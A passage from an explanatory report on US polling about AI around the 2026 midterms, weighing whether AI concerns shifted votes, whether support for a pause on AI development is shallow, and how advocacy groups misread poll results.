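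Another, simpler explanation for the result is that most voters seemed exhausted and exasperated by Trump, as PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports. AI may have added to this, since 67% of adults in AP-NORC's September poll disapproved of his handling of AI. But according to Fortune, few adults in that poll thought either party was better at handling AI, so it wasn't an obvious reason to switch parties.

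There is better evidence that politicians believed AI could sway votes, because they spent money on the issue. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, points out that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He hadn't seen their private polling, so he was inferring their reasons. But shortly before the election, campaign staff from both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centres were doing badly with voters.

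Politicians can respond to opinions that didn't decide the election, and this is the most likely way for public opinion on AI to affect federal law. Hashim concludes that AI didn't decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, but he expects Congress to pass a strong AI bill in early 2027 that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. If Democrats have 56 senators, they need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Congress can also pressure companies without passing a law. According to Hashim and colleagues, Representative Greg Casar said days before the election that Democrats would bring the heads of AI companies before Congress if they won the House.

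Trump would still have to sign any such bill, and he has opposed slowing AI development. The bill Hashim describes is also much closer to the guardrails most voters prefer than to a pause.

### Is support for a pause shallow?

Sceptics can argue that the two-thirds support for a pause would collapse in a real political fight. Few people rank AI highly as a political issue, so few have had reason to think about the downsides of a pause, and most polls don't mention them. If a pause came close to becoming law, its opponents would talk about China, lost jobs and delayed medicines until many supporters changed their minds.

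Several results fit this argument. Support for a temporary ban fell from 63% to 21% when voters could choose guardrails instead. In ITIF's 2024 poll, 35% still preferred responsible development when it could mean letting China lead. Support for a six-month pause fell by eight points in about a week in April 2023, before any long public debate about it.

Support has lasted for more than three years, in both parties and under many wordings. In polls from 2023 to 2026 that offered no milder option, between 51% and 69% of respondents supported a pause. Republicans and Democrats also give similar answers to some questions that mention competition. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked whether the United States should take a "careful, controlled approach" or move as fast as possible to be first with extremely powerful AI. According to Public Citizen, 75% of each party chose the careful approach.

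This reply is only partly convincing, because an opinion can stay the same for years if nobody seriously challenges it. The careful option in the 2024 question also included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists, and its wording left out the possibility that China might get ahead. Polls that include a drawback of caution give mixed results. Large majorities accept slower development in return for safety rules, but ITIF's respondents wouldn't accept China taking the lead in AI. Change Research reported in 2026 that voters prioritise AI safety even if it means falling behind China, so ITIF's result may be out of date or depend on how the question was worded.

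Support for restricting AI has mostly held up in experiments that present opposing arguments, but none has tested a strong case against a pause. When YouGov briefly stated the critics' view, support changed by one point. In a University of Maryland survey, 79% supported mandatory testing of AI after reading five arguments against it, but testing costs much less than a pause.

The data-centre votes are a better test of whether people stick to their position when their town may lose jobs and tax revenue as a result. Opponents won almost everywhere. Explaining the benefits didn't always persuade people. Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, told focus groups that data centres help power services such as GPS and Netflix. Some participants replied that those services already worked fine, so they saw no need for more data centres.

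A national pause would be different, because its costs would be spread across the country and its benefits would be less visible than a quiet neighbourhood. The sceptics' argument is therefore stronger against a pause than against slower development under safety rules, which people still support when a pollster states the cost. A pollster could test the argument properly by telling a random group of respondents about specific costs of a pause, then questioning all respondents again a few weeks later.

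### How campaigners cite the polls

Campaigners on both sides quote accurate figures but draw conclusions that the poll questions can't support. A memo from Public Citizen, which wants a crackdown on AI, cites Quinnipiac's finding that 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities. The memo uses this as evidence that voters overwhelmingly oppose AI's development, but the question was only about the number of jobs. The memo also omits that 69% of employed people in the same poll had little or no concern about AI making their own jobs obsolete.

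Groups with industry backing argued before the midterms that AI wouldn't shift votes. Reason reports that commentators who wanted to play down data centres as an issue cited an NBC News poll in which 3% of voters named data centres as the country's most important issue. One of them wrote that voters themselves were denying it was a data-centre election. NBC had asked for a single top issue, so a voter who ranked data centres second out of 20 would have been among the other 97%.
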